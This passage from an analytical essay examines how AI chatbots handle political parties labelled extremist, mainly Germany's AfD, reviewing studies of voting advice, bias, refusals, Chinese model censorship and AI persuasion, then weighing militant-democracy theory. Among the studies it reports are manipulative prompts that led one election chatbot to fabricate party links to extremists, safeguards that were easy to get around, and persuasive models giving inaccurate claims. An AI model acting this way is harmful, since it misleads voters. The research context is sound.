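Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit is a weakness because it leaves little space for two sides of an argument, although Gemini managed it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the method altogether. Anthropic's own test of even-handedness had put its models close to Gemini, so the choice of questions and answer length matters a great deal.

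### Recommendations and forecasts

Voters are more likely to ask a chatbot which party to choose than to ask its view on 38 statements. Researchers in Denmark created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting test, then asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, the chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first, although Venstre has led several Danish governments. An assistant can therefore leave a mainstream party out of its recommendations without any official finding against that party.

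For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, during Japan's 2026 general election. When a profile contained a left-leaning view, the models converged on recommending the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same position. A voter who opposed amending the constitution was 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to get that recommendation than a voter who stated no view. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when tested after the election.

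Miyazaki and Hall traced this to the text available to the models. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to everyone, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect text for AI companies. Some models also misidentified the party newspaper as independent journalism.

Japan's government regards the Communist Party as subject to investigation under its law against subversive activities, a status the party rejects. Assistants still recommended the party to left-leaning voters more readily than they recommended its unmonitored rivals, which suggests that they do not generally defer to security agencies. Evidently, models' access to a party's own material can outweigh what they have learned about its official status.

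In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) asked five chatbots to forecast how an AfD government and three coalitions of other parties would perform on 37 indicators for Germany and 25 for the state of Saxony-Anhalt. Each chatbot had to act as an economist at an independent institute and assume that the parties would carry out their whole programme. SuperGrok, xAI's paid chatbot, rated the AfD the most effective on 24 of the federal indicators and 12 of the state ones. DeepSeek did so once, and ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot never did.

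SuperGrok relied mainly on the AfD's programme and other party documents, while the others mostly cited research. Fratzscher took this as a strong sign that xAI was deliberately steering users towards the AfD, which Elon Musk has endorsed. That may be right, but the Japanese results show that a model can also rely on a party's publications because they are easy to find, so the forecasts alone cannot show what xAI intended.

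One indicator was the strength of democracy. All five chatbots, including SuperGrok, predicted that it would decline under an AfD government, according to the full tables from DIW, the economic research institute that Fratzscher heads. Forecasting this indicator is close to judging whether the party is a danger to democracy. But the prompt did not mention the party's classification, and the models could have based their forecasts on the party's programme, press coverage or the intelligence service's findings.

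### Accuracy about what a party wants

An assistant can disagree with a party and still describe it correctly. Before the 2025 German election, the chatbot wahl.chat was presented as a source of neutral information about party programmes. Dormuth and colleagues asked it where five parties stood on 38 statements and compared its replies with the parties' own answers. The two differed in 25% of cases, usually because either the chatbot or the party was neutral. They differed most often for the Greens (32%) and least often for the AfD (21%).

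Mistakes by wahl.chat could still mislead AfD voters. When the researchers asked whether the party was for, against or neutral on automated facial recognition at railway stations, the chatbot said the AfD was against it. When they asked only whether the party agreed, the chatbot said the AfD might be in favour.

The other chatbot, Wahlweise, gave an answer that differed from the party's own in more than half of all cases. Simple manipulative prompts also led it to fabricate links between parties and right-wing extremists. An assistant that reports official findings must attribute them to the right party, or it will spread a false accusation in the state's name. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) documents another set of prompts for the two chatbots, including one about each party's attitude to fascism. The testers took the subjects of these prompts from the intelligence service's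 website.

Newer models do much better when they have a good source in front of them. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a short passage with a party's position and asked what the party thought. Three smaller models then graded each answer on three points:

- **Faithfulness:** whether it reported the position without inventing or omitting anything.
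- **Impartiality:** whether it avoided praise, criticism and changes of tone.
- **Calibration:** whether it sounded as certain as the passage allowed.

With a clear passage, the assistants' scores for seven German parties, including the AfD, ranged from 94% to 99%. Average scores across parties fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one. The widest gap between parties occurred without a passage, when Qwen scored 28 points lower on the Left Party than on the others, largely because it answered from memory. GPT-5.4 instead always responded that the evidence was missing.

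The models tended to tone down the parties' language, and on this narrower measure the AfD was affected most. When the researchers replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score improved more than any other party's. The passages were otherwise identical, so the name alone had changed how the models paraphrased them. Asking for answers in English also narrowed the gaps between parties.

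Softer language does not clearly help or harm the AfD. Supporters may feel that the assistant has weakened the party's message, and opponents that it has made the party sound respectable. The softening matters for questions about extremism because German judges examine politicians' exact words, which users cannot judge for themselves from a milder paraphrase.

This finding is less certain than the others. No human checked the grades, and the graders disagreed more about softened language than about other kinds of partiality. The researchers had also rewritten the parties' statements to a standard length, which made some of them more intense than the originals. In the Dutch half of the study, removing the party names did not have the same effect on softened language, and asking for answers in English had an effect half as strong.

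### Why some parties' texts are harder to predict

Some differences arise before a developer trains a model to be politically neutral. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text on average. It equals 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, where a word with probability *p* contributes −log₂ *p* bits.

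Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words of a party programme. The first word has a surprisal of one bit and the second has three. The average is two bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each word were chosen from four equally likely options. If another party's two words had probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the average would be three bits and the perplexity 8.

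Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, applied measures of this kind to party programmes, parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches in 37 languages. They used ten open models, five raw and five trained to follow instructions. They ranked party families by predictability in each of ten languages and scored them from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest). Equal treatment would give every family a score of 2.0. Depending on the model, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

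In Portugal, for example, the largest raw model needed an average of 141 bits for a sentence from the programme of the far-right party Chega and 117 for one from the Socialists. The researchers matched the lengths of the texts. The radical left also did poorly in Portugal.

Parties whose speeches were harder for language models to predict also tended to get worse machine translations, so an assistant might serve those parties' supporters less well even if its developer wanted to treat everyone equally. Training the models to follow instructions hardly changed the pattern, which suggests that it comes from their initial training text.

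Official labels are probably not the main cause of this pattern, because it appears in countries with very different laws on parties. Unusual vocabulary or a small share of the training text could produce it. High perplexity also does not mean that a model opposes a party. The tested models were smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

### Assistants that decline election questions

Some assistants avoid the problem by declining to answer political questions. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings, an American research institute, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, but the other five had safeguards that were easy to get around.

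Whether an assistant refuses to give voting advice often depends on how much the user reveals about their political views. In Japan, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to recommend a party in 66% of cases and GPT-5 Mini in 55% when the voter's profile contained no political views. Both refused far less often when the profile included a single policy view. The two versions of Grok usually named a party either way. An assistant can therefore appear cautious in a test that leaves out the user's views and still give voting advice to most people who want it.

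Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that supports democratic elections, recommends that chatbots decline questions about how to vote and send people to official sources. It tested leading chatbots before the 2024 European election and found that they often got voting procedures wrong. More recently, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

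This is a good reason to send someone to the electoral office for a registration deadline, but a weaker reason to refuse to summarise a programme, since the newest models do that well when they have the text. An assistant that refuses every party's voters alike is also not deferring to the state. To detect deference, researchers would have to compare how often assistants refuse the same request about classified and unclassified parties, which none of these studies did.

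### Full deference in Chinese models

Chinese models provide the clearest observed case of deference to a state. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Taiwanese independence. The model refused about 85% of them, often with a statement of the government's position.

Promptfoo had chosen prompts likely to provoke censorship. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu used a more varied set of 145 questions about Chinese politics in a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese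 government narratives four times as often as American models. An American agency has an interest in that conclusion, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with it.

This behaviour combines levels 3 and 5, as Chinese law requires, so its cause is less mysterious than in the German tests.

The deference seems to be limited to subjects that concern the Chinese state. DeepSeek and Kimi answered questions about German policy much as American models did. A German user who tested DeepSeek only on the AfD would see no sign of censorship. Comparing it with foreign models exposes the censorship, but that method works badly for Germany because American, French and Chinese models have all learned from German news reports and may share whatever influence the classification has had.

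### Three explanations that the tests cannot separate

A model might match the AfD poorly because of the text it learned from, the policy views it acquired in training, or the official label. The Danish, American and Japanese results show that large differences between parties can arise without a label, but a label could still have an effect where there is one.

The explanations also overlap, because the label appears in the text that models are trained on. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's election report, *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election*, puts the words "confirmed far-right" directly before the AfD's name. The foundation is close to the Greens, but many news reports use similar wording. A model trained on thousands of such sentences may associate the party with extremism even if its developer never considered the intelligence service's findings.

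Peters and colleagues came closest to separating these causes when they removed the parties' names. Their result shows that the AfD's identity affects the answer, but not which part of that identity is responsible, because a model associates a party's name with everything it has learned about the party, including its classification, its leaders' reputations and its scandals.

A model's own values also make it harder to tell whether it is deferring to a national judgment. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for use in German public offices, including how well they fit the values of the German constitution and what they know about party positions. A model that criticises a ban on minarets because it values religious freedom is not deferring to anyone. It would be deferring only if an agency's finding changed its answer.

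### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test this directly by changing whether a party is labelled extremist and keeping everything else the same. This is difficult with the AfD because models have already been trained on text about its classification, and that training cannot be undone. Researchers could instead invent a party, write a programme for it and give the model a short factual profile. They would need at least four such parties: one on the left, one on the right, one separatist and one religious. They would also have to turn off web search, because the results might reveal that the party doesn't exist.

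Each profile would come in four versions:

- **No label:** the profile does not mention any official finding.
- **Label:** the intelligence service has classified the party as confirmed extremist.
- **Overturned label:** the service did so, but a court has since cancelled the classification.
- **Other bad news:** an authority has fined the party for late accounts.

The last version, which mentions a fine for late accounts, is a control. If the fine weakens the campaign speech as much as the extremist label does, the model is reacting to bad news in general rather than to a security finding.

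The researchers would then make the four requests from the first section, for a summary, a judgment on extremism, a campaign speech and voting advice. They would ask in German, English and Turkish, and present the user as living in Germany, the United States or Turkey. They would vary language and country separately because a model may react to only one of them. Four parties, four versions, four requests, three languages and three countries make 576 combinations. Repeating each ten times would produce 5,760 answers per model, far fewer than Miyazaki and Hall collected in Japan.

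The outcomes should correspond to the levels of deference:

| Measure | What a difference between "label" and "no label" would indicate |
|---|---|
| Share of relevant answers that give the finding with its author, date and current status | Level 1 |
| Share of programme summaries that mention the finding unasked | Level 2 |
| Share of answers that call the party extremist in the assistant's own words | Level 3 |
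| Length, quality and refusal rate of campaign speeches | Level 4 |
| Share of the programme's main points missing from the summary, and share of voting advice that omits the party | Level 5 |

People who don't know which version the model received should grade the speeches. The researchers would first have to delete any mention of the label, or the graders could guess the version.

The version with the overturned label is the most informative. If the model's answers resemble those it gives with no label, it is following the party's current legal status. If they resemble those it gives with the label, the label still counts against the party after a court has overturned it, and the AfD would have a strong complaint about how assistants treat it.

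A model may treat an invented party described in a prompt differently from a real one it has learned about from years of news, so a second test could use the AfD itself. The main hearing on the party's "confirmed extremist" label begins in Cologne on 10 March 2027. Researchers could give the same model versions the same requests every day, with web search on, from before the hearing until some weeks after the judgment, and include other German parties for comparison. If the speeches for the AfD changed after the judgment but those for the other parties did not, the likely cause would be the ruling or the news coverage of it.

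## Do the arguments for militant democracy apply to an AI assistant?

Most arguments for militant democracy don't apply to an AI assistant, because they justify action by a state that has a mandate from voters and answers to courts. The arguments still give a developer good reason to have the assistant tell users what a court or agency has found, and refuse to help any party with violence or with keeping people from voting. They give the developer little reason to have it write a worse speech for a legal party such as the AfD than for its rivals.

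### Loewenstein: fight the technique

Loewenstein compared the machinery of democracy to a Trojan horse that lets the enemy into the city. He also addressed the objection that no government can suppress an idea. Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, yet the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 8% to almost 20% in that time. Loewenstein accepted that socialism had survived because it was a real idea, but he argued that fascism was only a technique, which a state could defeat by passing a law against each of its tactics. He thought democracies should suspend rights temporarily, as they do in wartime, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

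Loewenstein's proposals were advice for an emergency more than a theory of when repression is legitimate. Nitzschner's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes them as pragmatic responses to the politics of the time. They depend on a legislature that can declare the emergency and later end it, which no company can do. They also depend on the targeted party having no real ideas. That is hard to maintain about the AfD, whose programme contained plenty for the Cologne judges to analyse.

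Loewenstein's focus on tactics is still useful to a developer. A law against political uniforms applied to every party that wore them. An assistant can likewise refuse to produce fake accounts, invented quotations or threats, no matter who asks, and its developer doesn't need a list of extremist parties to write that rule.

### What Popper actually wrote

People who want to restrict extremists often cite the philosopher Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945): "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance." Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, points out that the paradox comes from a note to the seventh chapter and that Popper barely returned to the subject.

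Popper then limited the claim, writing that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as "we can counter them by rational argument" and public opinion keeps them in check. He still claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue and answer with "their fists or pistols".

Fücks, in *No Freedom for the Enemies of Freedom?*, reads Popper's note as a call for "zero tolerance" toward the intolerant, but this leaves out Popper's condition. Mounk thinks the note doesn't call for censorship at all. His reading fits most of the note but is hard to reconcile with its ending, where Popper wanted to make incitement to intolerance and persecution a crime, like incitement to murder.

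Popper's condition for suppression is rarely met in a conversation with an assistant. Someone who asks whether the AfD is extremist is listening to arguments, and the assistant can supply them. If the assistant writes a campaign speech, the audience can't question the assistant, but the party's opponents can still answer the speech in public. Popper's note therefore supports refusing to write incitement, which German law and OpenAI's rules already cover, and answering with arguments in other cases.

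### Rawls and Kirshner: when restraint is justified

The American philosopher John Rawls set a stricter test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wrote that an intolerant group has no "title to complain of intolerance", but that others may restrict its freedom only if they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls did not say how to recognise when that danger exists, and called this a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve".

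In later work Rawls wrote that a society should "contain" unreasonable doctrines, meaning those that deny other people's freedom and equality. Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, develops this into a defence of party bans, in three steps:

1. People who did not know their own beliefs or position in society would choose a constitution that guarantees everyone basic liberal rights, since they might turn out to belong to any minority.
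2. Those rights therefore take priority over what a majority of voters wants at a given moment.
3. A state may keep a party out of office if the party would use power to abolish them, even if it has broken no law.

Schupmann's example is Hungary, where the Fidesz party won a free election in 2010 and then lawfully weakened the courts and the press, including by amending the constitution. Critics of militant democracy recommend better welfare programmes or more public participation, but in Schupmann's view they have no answer to a popular party that dismantles democracy legally.

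Schupmann also requires the state to give good reasons, act in public and under the rule of law, and let those affected appeal. The state may restrict a political organisation's access to power, but must leave the members their other basic rights. An assistant that quietly wrote weaker speeches for AfD supporters would break all these conditions. It would also penalise individual users, whom Schupmann wants to protect.

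Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) defends a narrower power. Kirshner holds that even opponents of democracy have a legitimate interest in taking part in politics. The state may step in when they interfere with other people's ability to take part, and it should aim to restore a system in which everyone can participate. Kirshner accepts that both intervening and doing nothing can leave a country less democratic.

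Kirshner and Schupmann would disagree about a party that kept elections free but took away a minority's religious freedom. Schupmann's theory classes such a party as a threat to the constitution, while Kirshner's mainly covers political participation. A developer that wanted its assistant to practise militant democracy would have to choose between the two theories, and the choice would affect how the assistant treated the AfD's proposals on minarets and headscarves.

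Kirshner's version is easier to adapt. The assistant should refuse to write a leaflet that gives immigrant neighbourhoods the wrong polling date, whichever party the user supports. But an ordinary speech doesn't threaten anyone's ability to vote.

### Kelsen: democracy must not save itself by force

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen was teaching in Cologne in 1932, a year before Hitler took power. In an essay that year, he argued that democrats must never use dictatorship to save democracy, and must stay true to their flag "even when the ship is sinking". The Nazis later persecuted him because of his Jewish origins, but he still held this view after the war.

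*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) traces Kelsen's position to his belief that nobody can prove a political value absolutely true. He concluded that every opinion deserves equal regard and that majority rule is the only fair way to decide. He would tolerate the peaceful expression of anti-democratic ideas but not the use of force. He expected majorities and minorities to compromise, which would keep extreme policies in check.

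Baume and Ragazzoni find weaknesses in both parts of Kelsen's position. He admitted that it can be hard to tell the spreading of ideas from preparations for a coup, but offered no way to tell them apart. He also never explained why a majority would restrain itself, particularly towards a religious or linguistic minority that can never hope to outvote it.

Kelsen's objection is to coercion by the state, so it doesn't directly apply to a company that turns down a customer. A newspaper that rejects an AfD politician's article hasn't overridden the will of the majority. But Kelsen also thought democracy depends on a "running discussion between majority and minority" in meetings, newspapers and books. If many people come to rely on assistants for political arguments, an assistant that won't set out one party's case damages that discussion, even though the party keeps all its legal rights. The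 damage is greater if the leading assistants all do the same.

*Democratic equality and militant democracy* discusses a related objection that militant measures violate political equality by giving some citizens fewer rights to participate than others. An assistant can't take away anyone's vote, but it can make campaigning harder for some citizens than for others, which is a smaller inequality of the same kind.

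### Who decides who the enemy is?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman revived Kelsen's position in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). They accept that democracy carries risks and can take some steps to protect itself, but insist that "the medicine must not be more dangerous than the infirmity". Their main argument is that a democratic vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because holding the vote already assumes an answer. Whoever declares a party an enemy of democracy therefore makes a decision with "an irreducible element of arbitrariness". People in power can then use the same authority to exclude more and more of their rivals.

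Baume and Ragazzoni argue that democratic procedures can draw such lines. In February 2020, Swiss voters approved a law extending the ban on racist discrimination to sexual orientation, and so decided by majority which statements were unacceptable. This supports their argument only partly, because the law limited what people may say but excluded nobody from politics. Baume and Ragazzoni take the danger of abuse more seriously. They cite West Germany's practice of barring people with far-left sympathies from public service, which did not clearly protect democracy.

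The charge of arbitrariness is more serious against a company than against a state. Germany's Constitutional Court applies a definition it has refined in published judgments since 1952, whereas a developer can choose any definition and change it overnight. Adopting a state's finding doesn't solve the problem, because the developer still has to decide which states to believe and how its assistant should treat the party.

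Another old complaint about militant democracy is that it is elitist. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* describes the charge that a top-down defence of democracy resembles technocracy, or rule by experts, and considers what citizens should do about intolerant parties. A company might claim to be acting as such a citizen, since a freelance speechwriter doesn't need a court's permission to turn down work for the AfD. But the party can hire another speechwriter, while a developer's refusal applies to all its users at once, including people in countries where the company has no staff and no one to hear complaints.

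### The argument from complicity

The best case for refusing to help is that anyone may refuse to assist a serious wrong, even without a mandate. If a party would end free elections, helping it win one could contribute to a harm that no later election can correct. States need procedures because they can fine, imprison and disenfranchise people, but a company that withholds a service does none of these things.

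The strength of this argument depends on the evidence against a group. It is close to decisive for a group that organises violence, and strong for a party that a court has banned after a fair hearing. It is weak for the AfD at present, because the Cologne judges were not convinced that hostility to the constitutional order shapes the party as a whole.

Whether the arguments apply also depends on whether the assistant's help makes a difference. The AfD can pay professional writers, and anyone can run a small open model on a laptop. A developer could fairly reply that every supplier could use this excuse. But if refusing barely hinders the party, the people who lose most are ordinary supporters with no speechwriter, such as a first-time council candidate.

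### What a court knows that a model doesn't

Courts are better placed than an AI assistant to test the evidence that a party is extremist. Judges can require the intelligence agency to justify its claims and hear the party challenge them, and a higher court can correct the judges' mistakes. A current model could read the German intelligence service's report of more than a thousand pages in minutes, but an assistant that forms its own opinion from news reports and party documents has none of these checks. The assistant would be rash to reject a court's findings on the evidence, or to leave them out when a user asks whether a party is extremist.

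But an assistant that relies on an expert should also claim only what the expert has established, with the same degree of confidence. If it reported a court's approval of the "suspected case" label as "the party is extremist", it would claim more than the judges did. It also has no clear expert view to follow when experts disagree, as the service and the Cologne court did over the same report.

Whether an assistant should adopt a judgment or only cite it depends on the claim:

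| Claim | Example | What expertise supports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The Communist Party of Germany was banned in 1956 | Adopting it, since the ruling itself creates the status |
| A specific event, tested in court | Batasuna's leaders headed a demonstration at which people cheered ETA | Adopting it if the ruling is final and the court independent |
| Whether a party meets a legal definition | Die Heimat seeks to abolish the free democratic basic order | Citing it; adopting it is defensible after a final ruling on public evidence |
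| Whether a party is a danger, or deserves a vote | The AfD would harm German democracy | Citing the finding as one consideration |

The third row is the contested one. The country's highest court ruled unanimously on Die Heimat and published its reasons, so an assistant could reasonably state the conclusion in its own voice. It could not do so for the "confirmed extremist" label on the AfD, which a court has suspended. Even for Die Heimat, naming the court is the better default because it takes only a few words and lets users check the claim.

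Adopting a court's description of a party also doesn't justify helping its members less. Judges' expertise in deciding whether a party meets the constitutional test doesn't extend to whether a private company should help a party member write a speech.

### What labels and bans do to a party's support

Evidence from the Netherlands is mixed on whether official warnings put voters off a party, though people who want assistants to repeat the warnings often assume they do. Joost van Spanje and Rachid Azrout (2019) found that news coverage stigmatising a party reduced its support. Van Spanje and Claes de Vreese (2015) found that support for Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party rose after a court ordered his prosecution for hate speech. The difference may be that a prosecution lets a party's leader appear as a victim.

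Exclusion can also affect what a party stands for. Baume and Ragazzoni cite work by van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug on anti-immigration parties, which suggests that including such parties encourages a democratic spirit better than excluding them. They also cite several studies since the early 2000s that found militant measures do more harm than good. But much of this research is about other parties refusing to cooperate with the excluded party, and an official classification may work differently.

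The AfD's results don't settle whether labelling a party extremist reduces its support. Its branch in Saxony-Anhalt came first in the 2026 state election despite being labelled "confirmed extremist", but it might have done even better without the label. Comparing German states doesn't help much either, because the domestic intelligence agencies labelled the branches they considered most radical, and those may have been growing for other reasons.

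Whether banning a party works depends on what its voters and leaders do next. The movements behind Turkey's Welfare Party and Spain's Batasuna both returned with more support than before. But after West Germany banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952, the far right stayed weak for more than a decade. The economy was also booming, so we can't credit the ban alone.

A developer therefore can't predict whether repeating a classification will win or lose a party votes. It should decide whether to mention the classification based on its accuracy and its relevance to the user's question.

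### How far conversation with AI shifts political views

The evidence on AI persuasion is much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a particular position.

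Conversations with the strongest models moved participants 9 to 12 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. A 200-word message written by a model moved people about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so about four of an initial ten points would last.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models persuasive:

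- **Facts and evidence.** Telling a model to concentrate on information raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive.
- **Personal details.** Giving the model information about the user added less than one point.
- **Extra training.** Selecting the most persuasive replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

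The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

These experiments concerned policy issues, and people's choice of party is harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested support for candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Changes in attitude don't always change what people do, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour.

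All these models were used to persuade, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. An ordinary answer about a party will probably have less effect, and in a real campaign opposing messages partly cancel out. But a shift of a few points could decide many elections, and the leading assistants have hundreds of millions of users.

This counts against letting an assistant campaign for the state's view. German ministers may not use their office to campaign against a party. An assistant that adopted the classification and argued for it in every conversation about the AfD could influence more voters than a minister's press release, with no court to stop it. It would also be more prone to the inaccuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. A sentence giving the finding, its date and its current status carries much less of that risk.

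The same results show that a conversation persuades better than a fixed text such as a speech. A developer worried about its influence on elections should therefore be more cautious about campaign chatbots than about speeches. It should limit or label such chatbots for every party, because refusing only the AfD would leave its rivals with the more powerful tool.

### Normalisation and grievance

Opponents of equal treatment say that it normalises extremist parties. If an assistant helps with an AfD speech as readily as with any other, users may conclude that the AfD is a party like any other. Some evidence supports this concern. The political scientist Vicente Valentim has found that voters become more willing to admit supporting a radical right party once it enters parliament. Assistants could add to this effect through millions of conversations.

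The best response is that an assistant can help parties equally without describing them all the same way. It can write the speech and, if the user asks whether the party is extremist, explain what the agencies and courts have found. Some users will only ask for speeches and never see that answer. German public broadcasters accept the same drawback when they carry the AfD's election advertisements. The party's seats in the Bundestag and most state parliaments have surely done more to make it seem normal than an assistant's tone could.

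On the other side, people argue that unequal treatment confirms what the AfD tells voters, that the established institutions are rigged against it. If an assistant wrote a lively speech for the SPD and a dull one for the AfD, anyone could post the two side by side as evidence. Loewenstein himself noticed that conflict with the state strengthened a fascist movement's sense of "persecution, martyrdom, heroism".

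Defenders of deference can reply that such a party will claim persecution whatever happens, and that a developer trying to avoid every complaint would let the party veto true statements about itself. This is right about factual statements. If the AfD objects to an answer that reports both the 2025 classification and the court order suspending it, the developer can point out that both are true and relevant. But it can't use that defence when a supporter objects that the assistant wrote a deliberately weak speech.

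## Whose values should a global assistant follow when countries disagree?

No single authority can settle how a global assistant should treat extremist parties. International human rights law is the best outer limit because it restrains governments and gives users a standard to hold companies to. But it leaves most everyday questions open, such as when to mention that a country has classified a party as extremist. For many of these questions, the assistant can report what each country has decided and let the user choose which perspective to explore.

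### Fair principles instead of one true morality

Researchers call making AI systems act on human values "alignment", and they disagree about whose values to use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating Silicon Valley's preferences as the default. The most influential answer comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that developers should look for fair principles rather than the one true morality. Every major moral theory has implications that most people reject. Even a developer who found the true theory could not convince everyone else by argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

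Gabriel discussed three ways to find principles that people with different values could accept. One is to look for principles they already share for different reasons, called an overlapping consensus. His main example is human rights.

Another method is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose rules without knowing who they are. Someone who might turn out to be an AfD voter in Magdeburg, a Muslim in Cologne or a gay man in Moscow would probably want an assistant that reports official findings accurately and doesn't help anyone incite violence. But this method doesn't produce a single answer, since Schupmann used a similar thought experiment to defend party bans.

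The last is to combine people's views by voting or some other procedure. Voting can fail even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three equally large countries rank levels 1, 3 and 5 on the scale of deference:

- Country A prefers 1 to 3, and 3 to 5.
- Country B prefers 3 to 5, and 5 to 1.
- Country C prefers 5 to 1, and 1 to 3.

Two of three countries prefer level 1 to level 3, two prefer 3 to 5, and two prefer 5 to 1, so whichever level is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel still saw value in democratic procedures, because they can give a decision legitimacy that a philosopher's argument cannot.

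### The user's country

There is a good reason for an assistant to follow the values of the user's country, because people there have to live with the political consequences of what it tells their neighbours. Rawls accepted that different societies, including some that are not liberal, could each live under principles their own members endorse. Gabriel considered applying this idea to AI, so that a system would follow the principles of justice of the society where it operates. On this view, a Californian company should not decide how much hostility to democracy is acceptable in Germany.

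Russia's ruling that the "international LGBT movement" is extremist is a problem for deferring to national judgments, because an assistant that did so would tell a gay teenager in Moscow that he belongs to an extremist movement. Gabriel rejected the idea that "whoever happens to govern a territory" may determine how AI is used there, and thought some practices are too oppressive to accept even if most people in a society support them.

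He also objected that decent societies with different ideas of justice still come into conflict, and that a global technology is hard to divide along borders. Both objections apply to democracies as well. A student who flew from Berlin to Istanbul might get a different opinion of the same Kurdish party from the assistant.

### The company's home country

A company's home government has the most power over it, and in a democracy voters can replace that government. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, argued in a March 2026 talk at Yale that if documents like the constitution are to reflect the will of the people, ordinary democratic law-making is a better guide than focus groups or expert panels. Carlsmith, who was speaking only for himself, added that American democracy alone would not be enough, because "the lives at stake are all across the world".

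If Claude should follow the US government because Anthropic is American, then DeepSeek should follow the Chinese government, even when a German asks it about Taiwan. A defender could limit this home-country rule to democracies, but American politics would still shape answers in countries whose citizens can't vote in American elections. Brookings notes that Trump's order against "woke AI" counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A German who asks whether the AfD discriminates against Muslims may need an answer that uses those ideas.

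### The company's own judgment

A company can react faster than an international court and can treat a Russian ruling differently from a German one. Carlsmith defended relying on a model's judgment, arguing that strict rules often lose the subtlety of ordinary moral thinking, which current models understand well. He also argued that a public constitution can restrain the company that wrote it. If Anthropic replaced the document with an order to obey its chief executive, outsiders would notice and could protest. Users who dislike one company's approach can switch to another company, though Carlsmith counted only three or four leading developers.

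Grok is a hard case for this view. In July 2025, a user asked it what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low birth rates instead. Musk had already endorsed the AfD by then, and he could have changed Grok's answers about the party just as quickly.

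A well-meaning company would still lack a procedure. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues object in *Examining Constitutional AI* that the public cannot see how Anthropic interprets its constitution and that users have nowhere to challenge the result. Meta, by contrast, must respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations.

### The user

The user also has a strong claim, since it is their conversation and, when they ask for voting advice, their vote. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that people with different values need to be able to customise an assistant within limits. A model tied too closely to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

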